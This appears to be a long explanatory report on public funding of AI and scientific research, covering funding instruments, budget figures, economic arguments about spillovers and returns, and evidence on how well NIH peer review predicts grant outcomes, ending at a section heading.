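# Government Funding of AI Research: Its Track Record, How Projects Are Chosen, and What It Means for Safety

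## How governments pay for AI research

Governments have funded research on artificial intelligence (AI) since the field began in the 1950s, and before that they funded most of the computers it would need. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a National Research Council history of American support for computing, estimates that the government provided about three-quarters of the funding for the whole computer field before 1960. Companies now pay for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, while public money reaches AI mainly through science, defense, energy and health agencies. Governments are debating whether to spend more, choose projects differently, or take over some of the development.

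"Public funding" covers several arrangements that differ in what the government gets for its money and in who decides what a researcher works on.

### The instruments

The project grant is the main form of funding for American university science. A researcher proposes a specific piece of work to an agency, which pays for it over a few years if it agrees. The standard National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant, the R01, typically provides a quarter of a million dollars a year. In the White House report *Science: A New Golden Age*, Kratsios (2026) judged that the R01 works well for a small team with a tractable question but poorly for a project that needs tens of millions of dollars and dozens of staff.

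A block grant funds a laboratory or team for several years without requiring approval for each project. If an idea fails in the first year, the team can drop it and try another without asking permission. NIH's Pioneer Award is somewhat similar, since it supports a scientist over a long period without tying the money to a fixed plan.

Under a contract, the government specifies what it wants and pays a supplier to deliver it. Contracts paid for much of early American computing. The Office of Naval Research ordered a machine for missile testing from Raytheon, which installed it in 1952. IBM built its 701 computer partly on the assurance that the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore would each buy at least one. When Livermore commissioned a supercomputer in 1955, it required bidders to use transistors instead of vacuum tubes, so the order advanced the state of the art, as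 the National Research Council observed.

A government that offers a research prize pays only if someone achieves the specified result. The usual example in AI is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) Grand Challenge for driverless vehicles. Prizes can attract far more money than they cost. A privately funded $10 million prize for suborbital spaceflight led the competing teams to spend hundreds of millions of dollars. Prizes work when the goal is clear but the method is unknown, and they do little for open-ended inquiry. Entrants also bear the cost of failure, which excludes anyone who cannot afford the loss.

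The government can also do the research itself. In the late 1940s, computers that the National Bureau of Standards had ordered from industry were running late, so the Bureau built its own. In 1950 that machine became the first working electronic stored-program computer in the United States. Research inside facilities that the federal government owns and operates cost $52.9 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the statistics office of the National Science Foundation (NSF). The Department of Defense accounted for 77 percent of that amount.

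Finally, an agency can buy a large computer and give researchers hours on it. This matters for AI because training a large model takes more computing than a university department can usually afford. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the government's annual account of its computing research, estimates $1.9 billion for high-capability computing infrastructure and applications in fiscal year 2025, though weather models and physics simulations use these machines too. The Genesis Mission, a federal program to apply AI to science, relies on the supercomputers of the national laboratories.

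### The path of one dollar

The National Science Foundation (NSF) expected to put about $549 million into AI research in fiscal year 2025, which began in October 2024. Several people have to decide in favor of a grant before the money reaches a computer scientist at an American university.

The president first decides what to request. The Congressional Research Service put the fiscal year 2026 request at about $181.4 billion for all research and development, down from an estimated $192.2 billion the year before. It found that funding would have risen for Defense and fallen for the other four of the five largest research agencies. The request for all NSF computing research was $836 million, down from nearly $2 billion.

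Congress decides how much each agency may spend, regardless of the amount requested. It normally does this through twelve annual bills, nine of which include money for research. When it cannot agree on new bills, it often extends the previous amounts, as it did for most agencies in 2025. Its approval gives an agency budget authority, the legal power to commit money.

The agency's leaders then divide the money among fields and programs. At the NSF, the National Science Board, a governing body of scientists and other outsiders, oversees this work. All 22 of its members lost their seats in April 2026, ten days before their report on the state of American science was released (Cobb, 2026, *NSB Report on U.S. Science and Engineering Released Amid Dismissals*). Within each program, staff write the calls for proposals, which determine the questions researchers can request money to study.

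Kratsios estimated that a scientist needs two to four months to draft a proposal and clear it through the university. Usually, a panel of working researchers from the same field then scores the proposal, a process called peer review, and agency staff use the scores to draw up a list of awards. A political appointee may also have to agree. Someone who applies to NIH in February is unlikely to hear back by the end of the year.

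When the agency makes the award, it incurs an obligation, a binding commitment to pay. The university then takes its share for buildings, administration and other overhead, after which the scientist decides which experiment to run. Overhead, also called indirect costs, averages more than 40 percent of direct research costs at NIH-funded institutions. At exactly 40 percent, about 71 cents of each dollar would go to the project and 29 cents to overhead.

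The other funding methods differ in who makes these decisions and when. At DARPA, one employee can do most of what the panel does. A government laboratory's own managers make many of the decisions there, and with a prize, the judges decide after the work is finished.

### Three meanings of bureaucratic review

People who object to bureaucrats judging science may be objecting to any of three practices, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

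Some government agencies let a program manager, an employee with technical training, select and steer projects largely on personal judgment. At DARPA, for example, program managers choose the projects and assemble the teams, and they can fund an idea that a review panel would have disagreed about.

A government can also ask a committee, or one eminent person, to review whether a whole field deserves support. A negative review can end funding for many projects that nobody has examined individually. Machine translation in the United States and AI in Britain both went through such reviews.

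Political approval means that a political appointee, who may know nothing about the subject, must agree to a grant before the agency awards it. The argument for it is accountability, since the appointee answers to an elected government and a panel of professors does not. Kratsios defended the general principle, arguing that only the parts of the system that answer to the political process can set priorities among lines of research, while scientists should remain free to design and carry out the work. But an official who approves individual grants can go from favoring one field over another, such as fusion over astronomy, to favoring particular laboratories.

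By Kratsios's count, the federal government imposed at least 270 new requirements on research grants between 1991 and January 2025. One study he cited found that investigators spend nearly half their federally funded research time on paperwork. This paperwork takes up researchers' time but does not determine which ideas are chosen, so Kratsios's call for less bureaucracy is consistent with his call, in the same list of reforms, for program officers to have more discretion.

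### Vannevar Bush and the linear model

The usual justification for government research funding goes back to *Science—the Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945). Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research office, wrote it in reply to President Roosevelt, who had asked in November 1944 how the country could keep the benefits of wartime science in peacetime.

Vannevar Bush's 1945 report, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, argued that better medicine, new industries and stronger defenses all depend on new knowledge, which comes from basic research. Bush defined this as research "performed without thought of practical ends." Nobody can predict which study will prove useful, but out of a large number, some certainly will. Industry will not pay for enough of this work, because it is under constant commercial pressure and basic research is "essentially noncommercial in nature."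 Universities are the right place for it, but their funding had not kept up. Between 1930 and 1940, research spending rose from $116 million to $240 million in industry, but only from $20 million to $31 million in universities. America could also no longer rely on Europe for basic science, because the war had ruined it. Bush concluded that the government had to pay for basic research.

Bush wanted a new agency to choose which research to fund. It would have stable funding, be run by people who understood research, and have no laboratories of its own. Universities and institutes would keep control over their staff and the methods and scope of their work. The agency would answer to the president and Congress. He thought the program would cost $10 million at first and perhaps $50 million a year after five years.

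Congress created the NSF in 1950, after five years of political difficulty, and gave the president rather than the agency's board the power to appoint its director. By then the Navy, the Atomic Energy Commission and NIH had expanded their own research funding, and the NSF never became the single funder of basic research that Vannevar Bush had planned.

Later writers drew from Bush what they called the linear model, in which basic research leads to applied research, then to development, and then to products. The model implies that a government can pay for basic research and leave the rest to the market, but it is a poor description of how technology develops. The political scientist Donald Stokes pointed out that much important work seeks both fundamental understanding and a practical result, as Louis Pasteur did when he investigated why wine spoiled. The transistor and the transformer, the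 design behind modern language models, both came from company laboratories.

Early computing doesn't fit the model either. In 1944 the Navy wanted a flight simulator that could imitate any aircraft. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took on the job, found that existing machines were too slow, and set out to build a general-purpose digital computer instead. They began work on magnetic-core memory while looking for faster storage. The project started from a practical need, and the military paid for it. The NSF did not matter much in computing until later in the 1950s.

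Bush's own view was subtler than the crude version. He praised the wartime push to mass-produce penicillin as a case of government coordination from the laboratory to the patient. His central claim, that private money will leave some valuable research undone, still holds even though the linear model failed. Economists now make that case in terms of spillovers, the part of a discovery's value that goes to people other than whoever paid for it. But his division of labor between government and business has weakened. In 2024 the federal government funded 40 percent of American basic research and business funded 34 percent, according to NCSES's *Executive Summary* of its 2026 science indicators.

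### What governments and companies spend

American agencies committed $194.2 billion to research and development in fiscal year 2024 and a preliminary $194.1 billion in 2025, according to the NCSES report *Federal R&D Obligations Increased 4.4% in FY 2024*. Little of this money resembles a grant to a computer scientist. The Defense Department accounted for half of it and the NSF for 4 percent. Almost half of the total went to experimental development, which turns existing knowledge into new products and processes, and only 24 percent went to basic research. The totals exclude the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency.

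Kratsios put business spending on research at about $700 billion a year. SSTI's *Useful Stats* reports a 2024 total of $765 billion from the newest survey, but that covers research that companies carry out, including some that the government pays for. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* gives the clearest comparison because it sorts all American research by who paid. Its estimates for 2024 come to about $743 billion from business and $186 billion from the federal government, a ratio of four to one. In the 1960s, the federal government paid for more research than business did. NCSES found that federal research funding peaked at 1.86 percent of national income in 1964 and had fallen to 0.63 percent by 2024, mostly because the economy grew faster than the budget.

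Spending on AI is harder to count. The latest official figure is the president's request of $2.8 billion for AI research in fiscal year 2026, though the National Science and Technology Council warned that its 2026 numbers may not match what agencies finally spend. Of this, $1.83 billion is for research mainly about AI, a category in which agencies spent $2.24 billion in 2024, including $322 million by DARPA. The rest of the request is presumably for AI work that agencies book under robotics, data analysis and other headings. An older series from NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, runs from $3.12 billion in 2023 to a request of $3.32 billion for 2025. Together, the two series do not show a simple decline, because NITRD described the older one as nondefense spending, while the new total includes defense agencies.

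American businesses, by comparison, reported $65 billion of AI research in 2023. That is more than twenty times the federal figure that year, although the companies decided for themselves which research counted as AI.

Capital spending by the biggest technology companies, including Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, is larger still, at hundreds of billions of dollars in 2026. It isn't directly comparable to a research budget, because it covers buildings, chips and equipment around the world. Much of the equipment will serve paying customers, and some of it has nothing to do with AI. But the spending does show the scale of investment a government would face if it wanted to build frontier systems itself.

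For other countries, the reliable figures cover all research, not just AI. NCSES estimated that China overtook the United States in total research spending in 2024, with $1.028 trillion against $1.009 trillion, after adjusting the figures to make them comparable across countries. Research spending was 3.4 percent of national income in the United States, 2.7 percent in China and 2.1 percent in the European Union. These totals combine public and private money, so they don't show how much the Chinese government or the European Union spends on AI.

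### Three questions

The first question about this public funding is whether it worked. Answering it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the funding, which is rarely easy to observe. Listing inventions that can be traced back to a government grant is not enough, because some of them would have been made anyway.

People also disagree about whether panels of scientists, program managers or political appointees should choose which projects to fund. Each method has a track record that we can examine.

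The source of funding may affect the safety of frontier AI. Companies answer to investors and customers, who may want a product soon, while government projects answer to ministers and generals, who may want a lead over a rival just as badly. Either pressure could hurt research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, and it is not obvious in advance whether companies or governments would be more careful.

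## The economic argument for public funding, and the returns measured

Vannevar Bush believed that industry would never pay for enough basic research, but he offered little more than commercial pressure as the reason. About fifteen years later, two economists who worked with the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the American military, gave a fuller explanation. Richard Nelson's "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959) came first, and Kenneth Arrow's "Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention" (1962) made a more general case. Economists still start from these two papers when they argue for public research funding.

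### Why a firm turns down worthwhile research

Suppose a research project costs C and is worth V to everyone who benefits from it, including the firm that pays. If the firm captures only a share s of that value, it will go ahead only when

sV > C

Society gains whenever a project's total value exceeds its cost, but a firm gains only if the share of that value it captures exceeds the cost. Suppose a project costs $10 million and creates $30 million of value, of which the firm captures 20 percent. The firm would spend $10 million to get back $6 million, so it declines, and society misses a net gain of $20 million. The firm would have to capture more than a third of the value to make a profit.

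Arrow didn't use these symbols, but he gave several reasons to expect a low s. Suppose tests show that a metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that purpose benefits from the tests. A second inventor who reads the results and decides to examine related metals also benefits, as do that inventor's customers. No patent office could trace all these people and make them pay. Employees also change jobs and take what they know with them. Selling the information directly is awkward too, because buyers can't tell what it is worth before seeing it, and after seeing it they don't need to pay.

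Firms underinvest most in basic research, because its results are useful mainly as an input to other people's research. A firm that wants to profit from those results usually has to keep them secret, which slows everyone else down.

Stronger patents would raise s but lower V. Sharing information costs almost nothing, so any fee for using it will keep out some people who would have benefited. Arrow also showed that s can be lower for bigger inventions, even if patents work perfectly. An inventor who cuts an industry's production costs slightly can charge a royalty equal to the whole saving. If the invention cuts costs far enough, the inventor earns more by letting the product's price fall so that more is sold, and customers keep part of the gain.

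Research is also risky, and a firm can't insure itself against a failed project, because the insurance would weaken its incentive to make the project succeed. A large company with many projects can absorb the failures, but Arrow considered this only a partial solution.

Measurements of s are scarce. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) cites one by Myers and Lanahan, who studied small firms with research grants from the Department of Energy. Using patents as a stand-in for value, they found that the firms captured 25 to 50 percent of what their research was worth. In the example above, a firm would capture between $7.5 million and $15 million from a project that cost $10 million. Some firms would refuse the project and others would pay for it themselves, and an official reading an application might not be able to tell which kind of firm had sent it.

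Nobody knows V in advance either. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) came to think that he and Arrow had treated the uncertainty of research too neatly, as if someone could assign odds to each outcome. Often no one has imagined the outcome that occurs. He also thought it simplistic to explain university research only as a response to market failure, when universities have their own traditions and ways of advancing a field. Arrow suggested estimating future returns from past ones and raising or lowering research spending accordingly, but economists at the time could not measure past returns convincingly.

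### Paying for what would have happened anyway

A low s does not by itself justify a grant. A different company might capture more of the value, a foundation might step in, or the agency might have misjudged the firm. Call p the probability that the project would have gone ahead without public money. If it would have, the grant adds no research. The money isn't wasted entirely, because whoever would have paid can now spend theirs on something else. But taxes discourage some work and investment, so raising a dollar costs society more than a dollar. If the extra cost is 30 cents, the expected net gain from the grant is

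(1 − p)(V − C) − 0.3C

With the same numbers as before, this comes to 20(1 − p) − 3, in millions of dollars. A project that nobody else would have funded (p = 0) produces a net gain of $17 million. At p = 0.5 the gain is $7 million, at p = 0.85 it is zero, and at p = 0.95 the grant loses $2 million. So an agency could spend most of its money on projects that would have happened anyway and still produce a net gain.

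That wide margin depends on the project being worth three times what it costs. If V were only $15 million, the agency would break even at p = 0.4.

The formula also leaves out how public funding affects private research. A publicly funded discovery can make further private research more profitable, so companies spend more of their own money on it. Economists call this crowding in. But public projects can also bid up the pay of scientists whom companies want to hire. Economists can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

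### What happened when funding rose or fell

Agencies try to fund promising fields, which makes the effect of their money hard to isolate. If cancer research gets a bigger budget just as a breakthrough makes cancer drugs easier to invent, patents will increase whether or not the budget helped. Economists therefore look for changes in funding that were unrelated to how promising the work was.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used NIH's funding rules to find differences in funding that were largely due to luck. Review committees, each covering one branch of science, rank the applications. Each NIH institute, covering a disease or part of the body, then funds its applications in order of rank until it runs out of money. Luck largely determines which branches of science get the last few grants. For every combination of disease,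 scientific field and year, the researchers took the applications within 25 places of the cutoff. They compared the money these applications received with what they would have received if exactly half had won, and treated the difference as a windfall. Past and future windfalls did not predict a field's current funding, as one would expect if they were luck.

An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, or about one patent for every two or three grants. The count includes related patents that never cite NIH-funded work. The total would not have risen if companies had cut their own research by as much as NIH added, so crowding out was at most partial. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 1.4, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice as large. Azoulay and colleagues got more precise and somewhat higher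 estimates, of 3.2 to 3.6 patents, when they used all the variation in funding, with statistical controls in place of the windfalls.

The value of the patents is harder to estimate. Azoulay and colleagues multiplied the number of patents by $11.2 million, an earlier estimate of the stock market value of a biomedical patent, and got about $30 million in company value for every $10 million of public funding. They thought this was probably an upper bound on the value to the companies, and it leaves out any benefit to patients. Few of the patents were tied to late-stage or approved drugs, about one for every $125 million of funding. About half of all the patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for, so the spillovers were large even within medicine.

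Researchers can compare small firms that just won an Energy Department grant with applicants that just missed. Fieldhouse and Mertens report that in Howell's 2017 study of these grants, winning roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital and also increased its patenting. This is good evidence that a grant helps the firm that gets it, but weaker evidence that total investment rose, because the venture capitalists might otherwise have backed a different company.

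*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2025) tests directly whether public research funding crowds out private spending, using data on industries across the rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and on firms in France. It relies on predicted changes in defense research because governments set military budgets largely for strategic reasons, not because an industry has good commercial prospects. Companies spent more of their own money on research when the government spent more. Fieldhouse and Mertens describe the productivity gains that followed as statistically significant but economically small.

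Babina and colleagues (2023) studied sharp cuts in federal funding at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. By Fieldhouse and Mertens' account, researchers whose fields lost money published less, especially highly cited papers, and their laboratories produced fewer high-tech startups. The researchers took out more patents, but other inventors cited those patents less. Private funders had replaced some of the lost money, and they had different aims. This complicates the question of whether research would have happened without public funding, because some of it did, but in a form less useful to outsiders.

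#### Returns to the whole economy

None of these studies adds up the benefits across the economy. Fieldhouse and Mertens tried to do so in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), and revised their estimates in December 2025. They searched the postwar budgets of five agencies (Defense, Energy, NASA, NIH and the NSF) for large changes in research funding that were mostly unexpected and unrelated to the state of the economy. They then tracked business productivity, the output companies get from a given amount of labor and equipment, for up to 15 years after each change.

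More money for nondefense research raised productivity, but the effect became clear only after 8 to 15 years. State and local governments also built more schools, roads and power systems after these funding increases. Fieldhouse and Mertens subtracted the estimated contribution of this infrastructure and concluded that a 1 percent increase in the stock of government research directly raises productivity by about 0.11 percent.

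From this they calculated a return of 140 to 210 percent on nondefense research. A rough calculation shows why the return is so high. Nondefense research makes up about half of the government's research stock, so a 1 percent increase in the nondefense stock raises output by about 0.06 percent. That stock has averaged 3.9 percent of national income, so the same increase costs about 0.039 percent of income. Dividing 0.06 by 0.039 gives about 1.5, so an extra dollar of research raises output by roughly $1.50 a year until the knowledge goes out of date. By the same estimates, nondefense government research accounts for at least a fifth of the growth in business productivity since the Second World War.

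Other economists have found high returns, but not this high. Jones and Summers put the return on all American research at 67 percent, and Bloom and colleagues put it at 55 percent for private research. Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute part of the gap to the government's larger share of basic research, which spills over more. Dyèvre (2024) gives some support to this view. Using data on firms and their patents, he found spillovers from public research two to three times as large as those from private research.

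Most of the extra nondefense dollars in their data went to NASA, yet when Kantor and Whalley studied the contracts for the moon program, they found lasting gains in local manufacturing output and jobs but not in local productivity. A local comparison would miss benefits that reached the whole country or came from NASA's own laboratories. Even so, an average that depends so much on the space race is a weak guide to the returns from a grant in computer science.

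Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest that Congress doesn't spend more, even if the returns are close to this high, because the benefits arrive too late and are too hard to see. They add that legislators can cut research grants quickly and with less protest than they would face for cutting public services.

Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimates for defense research varied too much to support any conclusion. The military keeps much of its research secret and spends more of its research money on developing particular products, either of which could limit spillovers. The benefits might also take longer than 15 years to appear. But Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2025) found that increases in military spending raise output and productivity in the long run, and they attributed this to the larger share of government spending that then goes to research. Economists have not resolved this disagreement.

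### The case against

The biochemist Terence Kealey argued in *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research* (1996) that science would do better without any government support. Nelson's review of the book for Issues in Science and Technology, *A Science Funding Contrarian* (1997), summarizes its three laws. The first is that countries spend a larger share of their income on research as they get richer, because they can afford to and because complex economies need more of it, so a correlation between research and wealth does not show that research caused the wealth. The second is that public money for civilian research reduces private spending on it. The third is that this funding leaves a country with less research, and less effective research, than it would otherwise have.

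Kealey compared Japan, whose government paid for little civilian research, with Britain, whose government paid for a lot. Japan still spent a larger share of its income on civilian research overall, and its high-tech companies were more competitive. He also pointed out that useful science often grows out of industry, as computer science did after computers were invented. And he denied that basic research was a public good, since some companies pay for it. That last point can be strengthened, because a company can copy a discovery cheaply only if its own scientists can understand it. Companies therefore have a reason to employ good scientists and let them do some basic research, even if rivals benefit too.

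Nelson thought many economists would broadly accept the first law, and he agreed that government programs to build products for civilian markets had mostly been expensive failures. But he argued that public research had produced enormous gains in American agriculture and that drug companies relied heavily on publicly funded biology. He thought business support for basic research was fragile. Large electronics companies had cut back their support once global competition meant that more rivals could use any results that leaked out.

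The comparison of Japan and Britain is weak evidence, because the two countries differed in so many other ways. Newer evidence mostly goes against Kealey's second and third laws. Azoulay and colleagues found more private patenting where NIH spent more, the opposite of what Kealey would have expected. Moretti and colleagues found that public research spending increased private research spending, but this is a weaker reply to Kealey because they studied defense research and his second law is about civilian research. Fieldhouse and Mertens did study civilian agencies, and found that private research spending rose there, though only slightly. American history since the 1960s can be read either way. Business replaced the federal government as the main funder of research, much as Kealey would have wanted, but productivity grew more slowly for most of that period.

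#### Scientists' pay

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, raised an objection that is harder to dismiss. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of trained scientists changes slowly, so when the government spends more, much of the money raises the pay of people who would have done research anyway. Goolsbee found this pattern in American wage data, above all for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was closely tied to defense. According to *rerouting the pork barrel*, an article on his findings, electrical and mechanical engineers also gained, but civil, mining and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defense, did not, a difference that a general rise in engineers' pay would not explain.

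Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research funding works might be 30 to 50 percent too high, because some of the money raises researchers' wages instead of paying for more research. Companies without federal money also have to pay the higher wages, so they do less research.

How much this matters depends on the study. Azoulay and colleagues compared research areas, and if NIH funding raises pay throughout biomedicine, costs go up in every area and the comparison won't show it. Their figure could therefore be too high for Goolsbee's reason. Fieldhouse and Mertens measured the output of the whole business sector, so any research that companies dropped because of higher wages has already lowered their result. Even if the full correction were applied to their lowest estimate, dividing 140 percent by 1.5, the return would still be about 93 percent.

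The supply of scientists also grows eventually. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that increases in nondefense funding led to more doctorates in science and engineering and more people working in research. Goolsbee's objection therefore applies most strongly to a sudden surge of money into a small field, and less to steady growth that includes training new researchers.

#### Competition and control

Public research can also harm established companies by helping their competitors. Azoulay and colleagues list this as one way that crowding out could happen. If public science makes it cheaper to enter a market, a company already in it will earn less from its own research and may do less. In its study of computing, the National Research Council emphasized how open research guides companies more than the spin-off products that might compete with theirs. Even where there is real competition, a smaller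 corporate laboratory is not necessarily a loss to society, because customers may be getting a better product from the new entrant.

Some libertarians object to government control of research more than to the cost. The Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government* cites inventors who preferred to work on their own, including the television pioneer P. T. Farnsworth and the aerodynamics engineer F. W. Lanchester, who had almost no outside funding. Because such a list leaves out everyone who gave up for lack of money, it is a better argument against directing researchers than against paying them. Arrow would have agreed with part of that argument. He thought individual talent mattered a good deal more than the firm, and suggested that governments contract with individuals and let them rent the equipment they needed.

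Arrow had doubts about public funding. Market failure shows that a well-run government could improve on the market, but not that actual governments do. He cited his RAND colleague Charles Hitch, who believed that governments shy away from risky research and centralize too much. In a comment printed with Arrow's chapter, Hitch described how the American military bought aircraft. Before the Second World War, manufacturers built prototypes at their own expense and flew them against each other, and the winner got a production contract. By about 1960 the Air Force was choosing from drawings and paying for development. The manufacturers had little to lose by promising too much, and the Air Force tended to pick the more optimistic proposals. Hitch could not recommend simply returning to the old system, because a new aircraft or missile by then cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion to develop,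 and no manufacturer could take that risk alone.

### What carries over to AI

For most work that makes AI models more capable, p is probably high. Businesses far outspend the federal government on AI research, and several rich companies are trying to make the same improvements, so if one passes up a promising idea, another may well pursue it. In the example with C = 10 and V = 30, a grant for such work would lose money if p exceeded 0.85.

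The calculation changes if the company would have kept its results secret. Suppose a project is worth $12 million to society when one company keeps the results to itself and $30 million when anyone can use them. A public grant that leads to open publication then adds $18 million of value, less $3 million for the cost of taxation, even though the company would have done the research anyway. How often this applies to AI depends on how much companies publish and how quickly their competitors rediscover what they don't publish.

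The case for public money is simpler when no firm can sell the result. A university group that develops a better way to test models for errors can't charge everyone who uses it, and a company that did the same work would be helping its competitors for free. Safety research is often like this, so firms may underfund it.

Goolsbee's objection applies especially to AI, because companies already compete hard for a limited number of researchers. *Defensive Hiring*, a study of the American economy from 1929 to 2020, argues that established companies recruit researchers partly to raise wage costs for potential competitors, and that this works best when researchers are scarce. If AI companies do this, an agency that tries to outbid them will pay inflated salaries and drive them up further. Paying to train more researchers would help bring salaries down, though not soon.

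The measured returns are a poor guide to what any particular AI program would earn. Economists can trace NIH's money so well because drug companies depend on patents and cite the papers behind them, whereas software leaves fewer such records. Returns are also slow to appear. If AI research follows the pattern that Fieldhouse and Mertens found, grants made in 2026 will show up clearly in productivity between about 2034 and 2041. DARPA's spending on AI counts as defense research, for which Fieldhouse and Mertens could not establish any return.

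This reasoning assumes that outsiders gain from research, but they can also lose. Suppose a company spends $10 million on a project that earns it $12 million and imposes $4 million of expected harm on everyone else. The company goes ahead, although the project is worth only $8 million to society, $2 million less than it costs. Here s is 1.5, and the market does too much research instead of too little. A subsidy for similar projects would make the problem worse. Research that reduced the harm would have a high V and, quite possibly, no private buyer. Some frontier capability research may fit this description, depending on how likely and how severe the harms are, and none of the studies of past returns included harms of that kind.

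## Peer review panels: how they choose and how well they predict

The returns economists have measured are averages over every project an agency chose, including the failures. An agency that could pick good projects more reliably would get more research for the same money. Most American science agencies rely on peer review to pick projects. NIH keeps its reviewers' scores, so economists have compared them with what the funded scientists later produced.

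### From application to decision

NIH assigns each application for an R01, its standard grant, to one of its review panels. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes how the panel scores it. At least three panel members write critiques and score the project's likely impact from 1 to 9, where 1 is best. The panel normally discusses only the half of its applications with the best preliminary scores. After the discussion, every member votes, and NIH averages the votes.

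Some panels score more generously than others. NIH corrects for this by turning an application's average score into a percentile, which ranks the application against others that the same panel reviewed over about a year. Lower percentiles are better, so an application at the 8th percentile scored better than about 92 percent of the others.

Program officers at one of NIH's institutes then read the scores and critiques, consider the institute's priorities, and propose a list of awards. An advisory council gives a second review, and the institute's director decides. Until recently, about half of the institutes used a payline, a cutoff beyond which applications normally went unfunded. With a payline at the 10th percentile, an application at the 8th would usually be funded and one at the 12th would not. Directors could make exceptions, and the Government Accountability Office found that 13 percent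 of the R01s funded between 2003 and 2007 had missed the payline.

NIH dropped paylines from January 2026, under a policy it announced the previous November (NIH, 2025). Institutes now weigh the scores alongside health priorities, the applicant's career stage and the geographic spread of funding. The pseudonymous researcher DrugMonkey (2026) reported in *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* that the share of applications NIH funds had already fallen from about 20 percent to 13 percent in fiscal year 2025. It fell largely because NIH had begun paying for several years of a grant up front, which leaves less of each year's budget for new grants. An application had to reach the 4th percentile to be almost certain of funding, compared with roughly the 9th before.

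Panels are also short of time. According to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), more than 35,000 applications were under review for the January 2027 round, already more than the previous record. Most panels therefore discuss only 30 to 35 percent of their applications. Applications in the middle third can still be funded without being discussed.

McKenzie (2026) reported in *FYI science policy briefs* that the NSF also cut the minimum number of reviewers for most grants from three to two, and that in some cases one of the two can work for the NSF. COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report* adds that panel meetings became optional. With fewer reviewers and less discussion, it matters more how informative each score is.

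### What the scores predict

In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published a study of more than 130,000 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They counted the papers, citations and patents that came out of each grant. They left out rejected applications, because a grant helps a scientist publish whether or not the panel chose well.

A score one standard deviation worse, about ten percentile points, predicted 15 percent fewer citations, 7 percent fewer papers and 14 percent fewer patents that built on the research. It also predicted 19 percent fewer papers among the most-cited 1 percent of their year. These figures compare grants reviewed by the same panel in the same year, from applicants with similar publication records, past grants, experience and institutions. Without adjusting for those applicant characteristics, the gap in citations was about 20 percent. So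 roughly three-quarters of the panels' ability to predict citations came from something other than the applicant's résumé, presumably the proposal itself.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, used the same data and reached a much less favorable conclusion. NIH seldom sets a payline beyond the 20th percentile, so they kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better. Within that group, the score explained about 1 percent of the variation in productivity. If someone took one grant with above-median citations and one with below-median citations, and guessed that the one with the better score was cited more, they would be right 54 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Of the grants with a perfect percentile of zero, 17 percent produced no citations.

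Both results can be true, partly because citations are so uneven. Fang and colleagues themselves estimated that a grant scored one percentile point worse earned about 9.6 fewer citations. A ten-point difference would mean 96 fewer, which is a lot when the median grant earned about 128. But grants with the same score differ by hundreds of citations, so the score is a poor predictor for any single grant even though the averages differ. In *What does peer review know?*, Clancy suspected that the two teams also disagreed because Fang and colleagues analyzed raw citation counts, which a few huge successes can strongly affect, while Li and Agha estimated percentage differences. He preferred Li and Agha's method but thought that the scores were not very informative by either method.

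Looking only at the best applications also makes any score seem less useful. Height helps in basketball, but it predicts little among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall. Suppose scores and later success have a correlation of r among all applicants, and that scores within a selected group are only u times as spread out as scores overall. The correlation within the group is then

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

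If scores follow a bell curve, u is about 0.47 for the top fifth. A correlation of 0.30 among all applicants therefore becomes

0.30 × 0.47 / √(1 − 0.09 + 0.09 × 0.22) ≈ 0.15

The reviewers are as good as before, but their scores now explain 2 percent of the variation instead of 9 percent. Fang and colleagues' result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 within the top fifth, or about 0.19 among all applicants by the same formula. This conversion is only rough because citation counts do not follow a bell curve.

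This is evidence that panels' scores are not meaningless, but it doesn't help an institute choose between an application at the 8th percentile and one at the 12th. Paylines fall in the range where the scores are least informative.

Rejected applications are harder to study, because most of the research never happens. In 2009, however, a stimulus law gave NIH $1.7 billion for projects it would normally have turned down. As Clancy recounts, Park, Lee and Kim (2015) compared these with projects that NIH had funded in the usual way. The usual projects produced 13 percent more papers and had a 7 percent chance of producing a paper among the 5 percent most cited, compared with 4 percent for the stimulus projects. The panels had ranked the two groups correctly, though many of the projects they would have rejected did well.

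Li and Agha also found that program officers occasionally funded applications with percentiles worse than 50. These grants, about 1 percent of the total, earned more citations than their scores predicted. This is some evidence for giving officials more discretion, but the officers made these exceptions rarely, perhaps when they knew something the panel didn't. Their judgment might not be as good if they overruled panels routinely.

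Citations are an imperfect test of a panel's judgment. The scientists who cite a paper belong to the same community as the reviewers, so a panel can predict citations partly by sharing its field's tastes.

### How often reviewers disagree

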